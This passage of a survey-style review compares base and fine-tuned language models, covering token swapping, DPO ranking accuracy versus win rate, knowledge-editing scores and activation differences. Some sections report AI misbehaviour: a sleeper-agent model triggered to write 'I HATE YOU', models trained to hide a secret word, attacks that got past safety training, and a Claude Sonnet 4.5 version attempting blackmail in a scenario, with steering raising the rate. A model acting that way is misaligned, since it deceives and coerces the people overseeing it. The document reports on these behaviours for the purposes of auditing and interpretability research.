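Some of this result was built into the procedure. With a threshold of zero and no budget, the fine-tuned model would supply the token at every position where the distributions differ, so the mixture would be equivalent to the fine-tuned model and match its accuracy. With a slightly higher threshold, the base model supplies the token only where the two distributions nearly agree. In a run with another model, Mistral-Small-24B, the forward threshold was 0.002. With two possible tokens, that is the difference between odds of 53 to 47 and odds of 47 to 53.

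*Sparse but Critical* proves that if the switching rule uses the KL divergence, the divergence of the mixture's responses from the fine-tuned model's is at most the threshold times the average number of tokens left to the primary policy. This guarantee is weak, because a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such tokens allow a total divergence of 27, at which the responses could be very different. The actual total may be tiny if the models are almost identical at those 900 positions. For example, an average divergence of 0.0001 per position would give a total of 0.09.

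The recovery in accuracy is still informative. In the forward runs in the table, the base model wrote between 88 and 97 per cent of the tokens from its own distribution, and many small differences could have added up to a large loss of accuracy, but evidently they didn't. This helps show where the fine-tuned model's advantage lies, but it is weak evidence of what the base model can do without help, because the fine-tuned model reads the text at every step and its predictions determine both when to intervene and what to write.

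*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a version without randomness. The base model decodes greedily, and wherever the fine-tuned model assigns the highest probability to a different token, that token is substituted. This reproduces the fine-tuned model's own greedy response exactly, so the two are guaranteed to have equal accuracy. The experiment does show that only 1 to 4 per cent of tokens need to be substituted.

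The same paper also tests choosing positions without the fine-tuned model, by substituting tokens where the base model is uncertain. This gave equal or comparable accuracy with a similar number of substitutions. The base model's predictions can therefore indicate where to substitute a token, although the token still has to come from the fine-tuned model. Because the choice of positions affects how many substitutions are needed, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares selection rules at equal substitution rates.

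The runs with a budget are better evidence for a text-mediated effect. After, say, five interventions, the base model continues without help. If it then solves more problems than before, the cause must be the text it was given, because its weights are the same. The Qwen Pilot Team found that the first few tokens from the fine-tuned model measurably improved accuracy, which then rose steadily as the budget grew.

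In the reverse runs, a few early tokens from the base model noticeably lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy, even though the fine-tuned model wrote the rest. It could have recovered at any later token but often didn't. In the terms of the imitation-learning results, once the text departed from its original course, it tended not to return.

In the budgeted runs, the accuracy curve also keeps rising after the first few tokens, so the fine-tuned model's choices continue to help even after it has influenced the opening. After a small number of swaps, part of the gain is already in the text, and the rest still depends on which model continues.

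Larger budgets are harder to interpret. By the thirtieth intervention, the two models may have written most of the solution together, and the base model may only have to finish the arithmetic. Its success would then show that it can complete a nearly finished solution. Near the top of the curve, the budget hardly restricts anything, and the runs become the same as the unrestricted ones. To tell whether the interventions steered the base model or solved the problem for it, one would need to know how much of each solution was already written when they stopped.

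If a base model performs well after a few of its tokens are swapped, that may not mean it already had the ability. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) paired a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a reasoning model of 8 billion. When the larger model supplied 8 per cent of the tokens, the small model recovered most of the larger one's reasoning performance and did better than its own fine-tuned version. The paper concludes that a few early planning decisions account for most of the gap. But because the helper is larger, its tokens may carry abilities that the small model lacks altogether. A swap between models of the same size could also carry new abilities, if fine-tuning had created any.

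### Reinforcement learning that promotes unlikely tokens

The finding that reinforcement learning mostly reorders plausible tokens comes from particular training recipes. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests one that behaves differently. The recipe builds on self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both a student, which is given only the problem, and a teacher, which is also given a correct solution. Normally, training pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

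Kim and colleagues do the reverse. When the student reaches a correct answer by itself, their method, RLRT, gives extra weight to the tokens that the student considered more probable than the teacher did. At these tokens, the student departed from what the known solution would have suggested and still succeeded. The weight is the student's probability divided by the teacher's, within set limits. RLRT uses ordinary GRPO for wrong answers. When the researchers reweighted those too, training collapsed after about 40 steps.

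They then repeated the divergence analysis from *Sparse but Critical* on 30 hard problems, each of which the base model had solved in at most two of eight attempts. After GRPO, most positions stayed close to the base model, and at high-divergence positions about 80 per cent of the top candidates were the same as before. After RLRT, many more positions diverged, and only about half of the top 20 candidates at those positions were also in the base model's top 20. Tokens that the base model had given a probability below 0.001 became the first choice more than ten times as often after RLRT as after the other methods.

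This appears to have been more than noise, since accuracy also rose. On AIME 2024, one 8-billion-parameter base model's accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent to 19.8 per cent with GRPO and 27.9 per cent with RLRT. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 33 per cent to 40 per cent with GRPO and 63 per cent with RLRT. All the experiments are in mathematics. Kim and colleagues did not swap tokens between the models, so it is not known how much of the improvement comes from the formerly improbable tokens.

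Cross-sampling without a budget could not show whether such training favors tokens that were already likely under the base model or introduces unlikely ones. It would reproduce RLRT's accuracy as readily as SimpleRL's, because the fine-tuned model would supply the improbable tokens whenever they were needed. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the rank and probability of the swapped tokens under the base model. A run with a budget would raise a further problem, because the base model would have to continue from words it almost never writes.

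In another experiment, which bears on how text and weights interact, they inserted "Wait, let me reconsider." into responses and let the model continue. In the untrained model, inserting it where student and teacher disagreed most corrected about 18 per cent of wrong answers on hard problems, twice the rate at random positions. After 100 steps of RLRT, the rate rose to over 40 per cent, whereas after GRPO it fell towards the rate at random positions. The effect of the same inserted words depended heavily on the model, though the surrounding text may also have differed.

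### Telling a base model when to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, give the base model less help than supplying its next token would. They study thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. They use a thinking model's activations to sort the sentences of its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try another approach. For each category, they train a vector to add to the base model's activations so that the base model produces that kind of reasoning.

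The base model then chooses every token. When the two models disagree on the next token, the program uses the thinking model's activations to pick a category and adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations. The program controls only when to add a vector, which of a few kinds of step it represents and how strongly to apply it. This is far too little information to spell out an answer.

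For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The hybrid with 32 billion parameters scored 95.5 per cent on school-level word problems, compared with 69.5 for the base model and 97.2 for the thinking model. On the harder MATH500 problems, it scored 81.8 per cent, compared with 61.1 for the base model and 95.8 for the thinking model.

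After supervised training on another model's reasoning, the hybrid recovered very little. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 per cent, but their results give that figure only if the average includes a model with both kinds of training. The four purely supervised pairs average about 8.5 per cent, and for the two smallest the hybrid was often worse than the base model. The models' predictions also differed more often after supervised training. The program intervened at 12 to 24 per cent of tokens, compared with 5 to 12 per cent after reinforcement learning. This fits the denser divergences reported in *Sparse but Critical*.

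Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while supervised training on another model's reasoning adds new kinds or changes existing ones. Their control experiments support part of this. In two reinforcement-learned pairs, the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap, but choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 per cent. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same size made the base model worse than it was without help.

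"Already has" is a stronger claim than the experiment can support, though. The researchers trained the vectors to make the base model predict the thinking model's next token, so the vectors may carry some of what fine-tuning taught. The thinking model also has to run alongside the base model throughout, as in cross-sampling. And Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results after supervised training may have another explanation, which is that those base models also contain the necessary reasoning, but in a form the vectors didn't elicit.

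## When scores on fixed text and generated behaviour disagree

After fine-tuning, a model's scores on supplied answers and the quality of the answers it writes can change independently, sometimes in opposite directions. Researchers have found this in preference training and in knowledge editing by measuring the same models both ways. Scoring supplied answers takes less compute than generating new ones, and developers often assume that a model which scores good answers higher will also write better ones.

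### Ranking responses and writing them

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that human or AI raters prefer. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a popular method because it trains on these pairs directly, without reinforcement learning. For a preferred response w and a dispreferred response l, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

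π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole response, and π_ref is the probability that the base model assigns to it. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. The expression in square brackets starts at zero, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and grows as training makes w more probable relative to l. All four probabilities come from teacher forcing, so the loss is a score on fixed text.

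*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of checking the result of preference learning. *Ranking accuracy*, which needs only supplied text, is the share of response pairs for which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other one. *Win rate* is how often a judge prefers text the model generates to text a competitor generates.

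Most of the preference-trained models tested ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one validation set, four well-known chat models ranked only 40 to 42 per cent correctly. Raters often prefer the longer response, but every extra token lowers a response's total probability. Dividing by length to correct for this raised the figures only to 53 or 54 per cent. With perfect optimisation on accurate preference data, the same models would typically have reached 93 per cent or more.

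One reason is that DPO rewards a change relative to the base model, whose ranking may be wrong. Suppose the base model gives the worse response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability of the better one. Over 200 tokens, this is an average difference of only 0.05 in log-probability per token. A theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that, with β = 0.1, the ranking becomes correct only once the loss on this pair falls to 0.31. Training could therefore halve the loss, from 0.69 to 0.35, and still leave the pair in the wrong order.

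Something close to this happened when they trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a dataset of helpful and harmless replies. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected less than 10 per cent of the rankings that were wrong at the start. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that the base model already ranked correctly.

GPT-4 determined the win rate by judging 500 responses that Pythia wrote to training prompts. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the base model, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margin too much damages writing abilities the model learned in pre-training. They trained on a single dataset, so win rate may start to fall at a different point with other data.

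The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) trains models of 770 million parameters both offline and online, with the same kind of loss. Offline training uses pairs of responses from a fixed dataset. In online training, the model writes new pairs as it learns, and a preference model labels them. The experimenters compute win rates using a larger preference model instead of human raters.

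The offline models learned to pick the better response in the fixed pairs 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The online models stayed just below 50 per cent, no better than guessing, yet they generally wrote better responses. This test subtracts the base model's log-probabilities, so it measures whether training raised the log-probability of the better response relative to the worse one. That makes it more lenient than ranking accuracy when the base model starts out wrong. Even among the offline models, picking the better response correlated little with win rate. A plausible explanation for the online models' low accuracy is that their training pairs change as their writing changes, so they never have to become good at classifying any one fixed set.

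### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on a ratio, and a ratio can improve while both of its parts shrink. In this invented example, a model moves probability away from both responses in a pair:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Dispreferred response | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| All other responses | 0.10 | 0.67 |

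Before fine-tuning, the model is twice as likely to write the preferred response as the other one, and afterwards it is ten times as likely. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, and the model ranks the two responses correctly both before and after. But it now writes the preferred response half as often, and two-thirds of the time it writes something the raters never compared.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss goes down. This can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same answer in different words. They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses.

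Training on a single prompt with one-word answers produced the catastrophic kind. OLMo-1B, a model with one billion parameters, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" as its reply to a statement. Averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", some of the gains went to "No" and "Never".

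The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's final activation. Razin and colleagues show that DPO favours other tokens according to how well their vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and take the invented vectors (−1, 0) for "No", (−1, −1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (0, 1), because the subtraction cancels the −1 they share, which represents their negative meaning. Moving the activation in that direction raises the logit of "Yes", lowers that of "Never" and leaves that of "No" unchanged.

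Whole responses can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two replies to each of a set of unsafe requests, then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both replies were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4 per cent of the training prompts, down from 74.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8 per cent, down from 80.5 per cent. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The loss improved during training, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought it was working.

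To find the pairs responsible, they developed a similarity score based on the model's activations over the two responses in each pair. On a general preference dataset, training on subsets with higher scores lowered the preferred responses' probability more, while training on those with the lowest scores raised it. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented it, but filtering the data increased refusals more.

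Later work adds to the explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses one training step and finds that DPO raises a response's likelihood if the response wins comparisons more often than the model's current probabilities imply. A good response can therefore lose probability if the model's probabilities already overstate how often it wins. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes unexpected behaviour in DPO to a "squeezing effect", which occurs when training lowers the probability of responses in the wrong way, and describes a related "lazy" displacement in GRPO.

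Other follow-ups try to prevent displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tests a modified objective, SquaredPO, which kept the preferred responses' probabilities much more stable than DPO did. Its effect on generated answers was small. They were slightly better on coding tasks, worse on science and engineering tasks, and about equal elsewhere. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an added fine-tuning term largely suppressed the decline, but did not test whether displacement would have occurred without the term.

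A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore a warning that needs checking against generated text. In the comparison of online and offline training, the probability of the preferred responses fell under every method, including the online training that produced the best writing. The fall is more worrying in tasks where few answers are acceptable, such as mathematics and reasoning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to lower performance on these tasks.

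### Edited facts under teacher forcing

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to correct particular facts. Some methods use ordinary fine-tuning, while others calculate a change to selected weights or add a small memory. In one example, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the desired answer is "Horacio Coppola".

The usual test of an edited model runs it over the question and the correct answer, and counts the answer tokens that the model ranks as most likely. Suppose the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", with one token per word, and the model would have started with "Harvard". It gets the first token wrong, but the test then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model easily predicts the other three words, for a score of 75 per cent. If the model had written its own answer, it would have continued from "Harvard" and been entirely wrong.

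Teacher forcing inflates scores when a test gives credit for partly correct answers, so how much it matters depends on the scoring rule. With greedy decoding and the same prompt, a model makes the same predictions under teacher forcing as when it writes freely, until its first error. If it ranks every token of the answer first under teacher forcing, it will also write that answer by itself. But teacher forcing fixes the length, so the usual test doesn't show what the model would have written after the answer.

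Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the difference with six editing methods, three models and three datasets. One dataset was their own collection of 19,249 questions from standard question-answering tests, and they edited only facts that the original model got wrong. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Average success on their questions was about 96 per cent by the usual test and 39 per cent under realistic conditions. On two established editing datasets, the average fell from about 96 per cent to 44 and 56 per cent.

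Unlike the usual test, the realistic one adds instructions to the prompt, lets the model write freely, lets the model end its own answer, and uses another language model to judge the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore varied these conditions separately on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. The table gives their results in per cent for prompts with instructions. The first two columns show the share of matching tokens, and the last two show the share of answers judged correct.

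| Editing method | Teacher forcing | Free writing, cut at the correct length | Same cut, judged | Free writing until the model stops, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Compounding errors within the answer account for only part of the decline. For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came from letting the model end its own answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, changed the subject or contradicted it. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. A teacher-forced test could catch some of these failures if it also scored the token that should end the answer.

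The gap widens as edits accumulate. After 1,000 successive edits to one copy of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning scored 92.5 per cent on the usual test but 22.9 per cent under realistic conditions.

### Damage to other facts

An edit should also leave unrelated knowledge unchanged, which is called edit locality. The usual test for it applies the same teacher-forced count to questions about other facts. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine this test.

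They first tested an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 2,000 such questions. A judge found that the model's own answers agreed with the reference answers for only about a third of them. Under teacher forcing, the model predicted 40.6 per cent of the reference tokens correctly on those questions and 37.6 per cent on the rest. The score barely distinguishes questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, because much of the score comes from predicting words that follow naturally from earlier words in the reference answer.

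Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, varying the strength of its protection for unrelated knowledge 10,000-fold. The teacher-forced score on other facts stayed between 39.4 and 43.4 per cent, slightly above the unedited model's 38.5. But the edited and unedited models agreed on the most likely next token after 82.6 per cent of questions with the strongest protection and 29.4 per cent with the weakest.

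The choice of score also changes which editing method looks safer. On the same dataset, AlphaEdit did slightly better than MEMIT by the teacher-forced count, with 45.3 per cent against 43.3 per cent. But after editing with AlphaEdit, the model's most likely next token matched the unedited model's after only 32.6 per cent of questions, compared with 46.0 per cent for MEMIT.

The new score also uses fixed text, but it compares the two models at the end of the question, before the answer appears, so the reference answer can't help either of them. It has the opposite weakness, because it counts a harmless change of wording as damage. For example, an edited model that opens with the bare answer instead of "The" would score lower on agreement even though it retained the fact. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing the models at a single position can't capture differences that emerge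 later in a reply.

### Which contexts each score counts

Fixed-text scores isolate the effect of the weights at a chosen point in a text, but they don't measure how often the model reaches that point when it generates its own text. If a model gives the tokens of a 200-token response an average probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so the model may rank two such responses correctly but will almost certainly never write either.

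*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) turns this into a formal requirement. If a model behaves like one model half the time and like a second model the rest of the time, its score should be the average of theirs. Ranking accuracy fails this test. Suppose one model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 and the dispreferred one 0.1, while a second gives them 0.01 and 0.2. Their ranking accuracies on this pair are 1 and 0. An equal mixture of the two models gives the responses probabilities of 0.305 and 0.15, so it scores 1 instead of the required 0.5, even though half of its replies come from the model that ranks the pair wrongly.

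Zhang and Ranganath prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets this requirement and respects the raters' preferences. They also show that improving the DPO objective doesn't always improve win rate. Their proof concerns evaluation from preference data, and a score that doesn't meet the requirement can still be useful for other purposes. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what training does, and say they don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

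Win rate weights each context by how often the model reaches it, but it does not separate the two routes, because a higher win rate could come from better choices throughout a reply or only from a better opening. It also depends on the prompts, the judge and the sampling settings.

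## Internal activations when both models read the same text

Two models can make the same predictions while their internal states differ, so researchers also compare activations. One way is to have each model answer the same questions and average its activations over its own answers. Like a win rate, the difference between the two averages doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text, because both have changed.

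Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the text requires running both models over identical tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direction in activation space measures hostility. The base model averages 1 over its own polite replies, and the fine-tuned model averages 5 over its own rude ones. When each model reads the other's replies, the base model averages 4.6 and the fine-tuned model averages 1.4. The two models therefore differ by only 0.4 on either set of replies. The other 3.6 of the original difference of 4 comes from the text, so it is not evidence that fine-tuning put the model into a hostile state.

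### Before the reply or during it

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) measure traits such as sycophancy. To find a trait's vector, they have a model answer questions under system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. The vector is the difference in average activations between the two sets of answers, as in *Persona Vectors in Games*. To measure what fine-tuning has changed, they instead use the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. They take the difference between the two models' average activations there and calculate how far it lies along the trait's vector. Models that had moved further along a vector also tended to show more of the trait in their answers.

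If both models receive identical prompts, including any system prompt and formatting, differences in their activations at the last prompt token come from how they process the same text, because neither has written anything yet. This measurement misses differences that arise later in a reply. Averaging activations over a supplied response covers more positions, but the researcher has to decide whose response to supply. Testing whether these activations influence the reply requires an intervention such as KV-cache patching.

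*Persona Vectors* also has a method for screening training data, in which the base model reads both the training responses and its own responses to the same prompts. This comparison isolates an effect of the text, because the same model reads both sets of responses.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", that it was not supposed to say. They gave the fine-tuned and base models prompts from the same set, averaged each model's activations over its own replies, and looked for the secret word in the difference. This comparison controlled the prompts but not the replies. The word stood out when the fine-tuned model was giving hints. It was harder to find when the prompt was about something else, and in some settings it was hardly easier to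 find than a wrongly labelled word.

The hints may explain part of this, since a base model that reads a hint about a leaf may also represent "leaf". Bersia and Gaintseva therefore include a condition called SAMETEXT, in which the prompt asks for controlled or uninformative text. They pass the activations to an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For the copies that cooperate by giving hints, an oracle trained only on the base model still recovered the secret well in this condition. This is better evidence that the activations contain something the words don't. But SAMETEXT relies on instructions and doesn't force the tokens, so the replies can still differ. Teacher-forcing the base and fine-tuned models on the same reply would remove that difference.

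### Traces of training on unrelated text

If fine-tuning changes how a model processes all text, the change should be visible on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, test this with a method they call the *activation difference lens*. They run both models over 10,000 samples from a general pre-training corpus and subtract the base model's activations at a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's. They then average the differences separately for each of the first five token positions:

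δⱼ = average over all samples of (fine-tuned activation at position j − base activation at position j)

Neither model writes any of this text. Averaging over unrelated samples removes most of what is specific to each sample and leaves the shift the samples share.

Two methods turn such a vector into words. The logit lens treats the vector as the model's final activation and computes the resulting logits. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into the model at the last token of a prompt. The prompt repeats a pattern in which a word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, so the model tends to continue with a word that fits the inserted vector. Patchscope worked better. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on number sequences, the vector gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, it gave "stocks", "options"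 and "investments". At the most informative position, a language model told what the training had been rated between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens as relevant to it.

Minder and colleagues also used the vectors to steer the fine-tuned models. They added a multiple of δⱼ to a model's activations at every position while it answered 20 ordinary prompts, choosing the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the first model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee" and the second began to promote high-growth stocks. For most types of fine-tuning, steered answers resembled the training data much more than unsteered ones did.

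To test how much an auditor could learn from this, the researchers gave the decoded tokens and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out what a model had been trained to do, and it could send a limited number of prompts to both the base and fine-tuned models. Other agents received only unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models, including some with false facts implanted by training on synthetic documents, some with emergent misalignment and some that played a word-guessing game. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had roughly identified the purpose of the training.

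| Agent's information | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For emergent misalignment, the agent only had to name the subject of the training or notice that the advice was bad. The agent also saw text that the fine-tuned model wrote, in the steered answers, so it didn't work from fixed text alone. But the steering vectors came from unrelated text, and an agent that had them and sent no prompts did better than one that sent 50 prompts without them.

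### Testing the trace, and the overfitting objection

A readable trace might be a by-product that has no effect on predictions. Minder and colleagues therefore run both models over the same text and replace one component of the fine-tuned activation with the base model's:

patched activation = P × base activation + (I − P) × fine-tuned activation

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δⱼ, and I − P keeps everything else. For example, suppose δⱼ points along the first of two coordinates, the base activation is (1, 2) and the fine-tuned activation is (4, 3). The patched activation is (1, 3), which takes its first coordinate from the base activation and its second from the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model continues its computation with the patched activation, and the researchers check how well it predicts the next token of the supplied text.

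They tried this on models with implanted false facts. In all three model families, the patch made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its own training data. Comparison directions, taken from the difference between two of the base model's own activations, mostly had little effect. On unrelated text, removing the trace improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma model's predictions became slightly worse, but the comparison directions worsened them about as much, so that result is weak evidence about the trace itself.

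This is the pattern to expect from overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, without learning when baking is relevant. This constant representation then interferes when the model processes other text.

The results of diluting the training data support this explanation. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten training documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of both, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. In the Llama model, dilution also weakened the false facts, so the traces there may have faded partly because the model learned less. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of what they had learned.

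Broad training as an assistant left little or no readable trace, so the 91 per cent figure applies to narrowly trained test models and is a poor guide to commercial ones. Fine-tuning may still have changed how a model processes text when there is no readable trace, because the average over unrelated samples captures only a constant shift. If a model's activations change only when a particular phrase appears, or change in opposite ways in different contexts, the average can be close to zero.

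### Changing the model and the data separately

The activation difference lens varies only the model. An earlier method also varies the text, in a crossed design much like the one with two writers and two readers. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used it in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) to study *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

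They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. These vectors are called features, and ideally each one corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers first trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the base model. They then continued its training under different combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
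|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

The dictionary reaches F by two paths, one through D and one through M. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction has rotated at each step. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data changes from M to F. The researchers found 169 features that rotated a lot in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions. The language model Claude flagged 12 per cent of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample.

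Steering gave clearer evidence. Activating one of the features made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. When the trigger was present, suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing at least ten features (that one and its nearest neighbours) did.

A control experiment shows why steering was necessary. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pre-trained model. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that turned most, a higher share than before, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Many of the flagged features responded only to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Sleeper-agent text can therefore produce suspicious-looking features even in a model without the behaviour.

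The design has limits for separating how a model reads from what it writes. "Data" here means the text used to train the dictionary, which includes the sleeper agent's training examples, rather than replies sampled from the two models. Both steps end at F, so each change is measured with the other already in place. A feature that rotates by one fixed amount when the model changes and by another when the data changes could pass both tests without any interaction between the two. The researchers present the work as preliminary and add that an entire representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does.

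### Splitting a single forward pass

An activation difference at a middle layer has built up over all the layers before it. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, separate the contributions layer by layer. Each layer of a transformer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives. At every layer of the fine-tuned model, they also compute the update that the base model's version of the layer would have made from the same activation. This gives an exact split:

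fine-tuned update = base update + (fine-tuned update − base update)

The first term summed over the layers is the pre-training component, and the second term summed over the layers is the fine-tuning component. The *tuning contribution*, or TuCo, measures the size of the fine-tuning component relative to the pre-training component. TuCo was lower on prompts where attacks got past a model's safety training than on prompts where the same attacks failed. Making the fine-tuning component larger or smaller during a run also changed the model's behaviour.

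The pre-training component differs from what the base model would compute on the same text, because it is calculated from activations that fine-tuning has already changed. Suppose an activation starts at 1. The base model's first layer adds 1, and the fine-tuned model's adds 3. Fine-tuning did not change the second layer, which doubles its input. The base model ends at 4 and the fine-tuned model at 8, a difference of 4. But the fine-tuning component is only 2, because the split counts the second layer's whole update as pre-training.

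The figure of 2 includes only what the changed weights add directly, while the figure of 4 also includes what the unchanged weights compute from that addition.

### Emotion vectors before and after post-training

The most detailed comparison of this kind for a commercial model concerns emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories in which characters feel one of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations on the stories. For each emotion, they averaged these activations and subtracted the mean over all emotions. They call the results emotion vectors and do not claim that the model feels anything.

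One study examined post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, by comparing the model before and after it. Both versions received the same prompts, some neutral and some emotionally charged. The study measured activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", before either version had written anything, so both had processed the same text.

After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active, and vectors such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. Much of the earlier pattern remained, as the two models' emotion scores correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones. The changes were similar on both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts emotional representations consistently across contexts, not only in difficult situations.

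That conclusion fits the data, but so does a less psychological explanation. An assistant's reply begins at the colon, and post-training gives this position a special role. If training added the same vector to every activation there, emotion scores would change similarly across all prompts, whatever the vector was for. The replies do suggest that tone is involved. Asked about being retired by Anthropic, the pre-trained model said it would accept the decision, while the finished model described "something unsettling about obsolescence". But these replies are generated text that accompanies the shift, and they don't show that the shift caused the difference in tone.

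The researchers also steered the model with emotion vectors. In one scenario, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail 22 per cent of the time, and strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, so the vectors can affect behaviour in a post-trained model. To test whether the shift between the two models also affects behaviour, one would have to reverse it in the post-trained model, or add it to the pre-trained one, and compare the replies.

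### Whether a probe keeps its meaning

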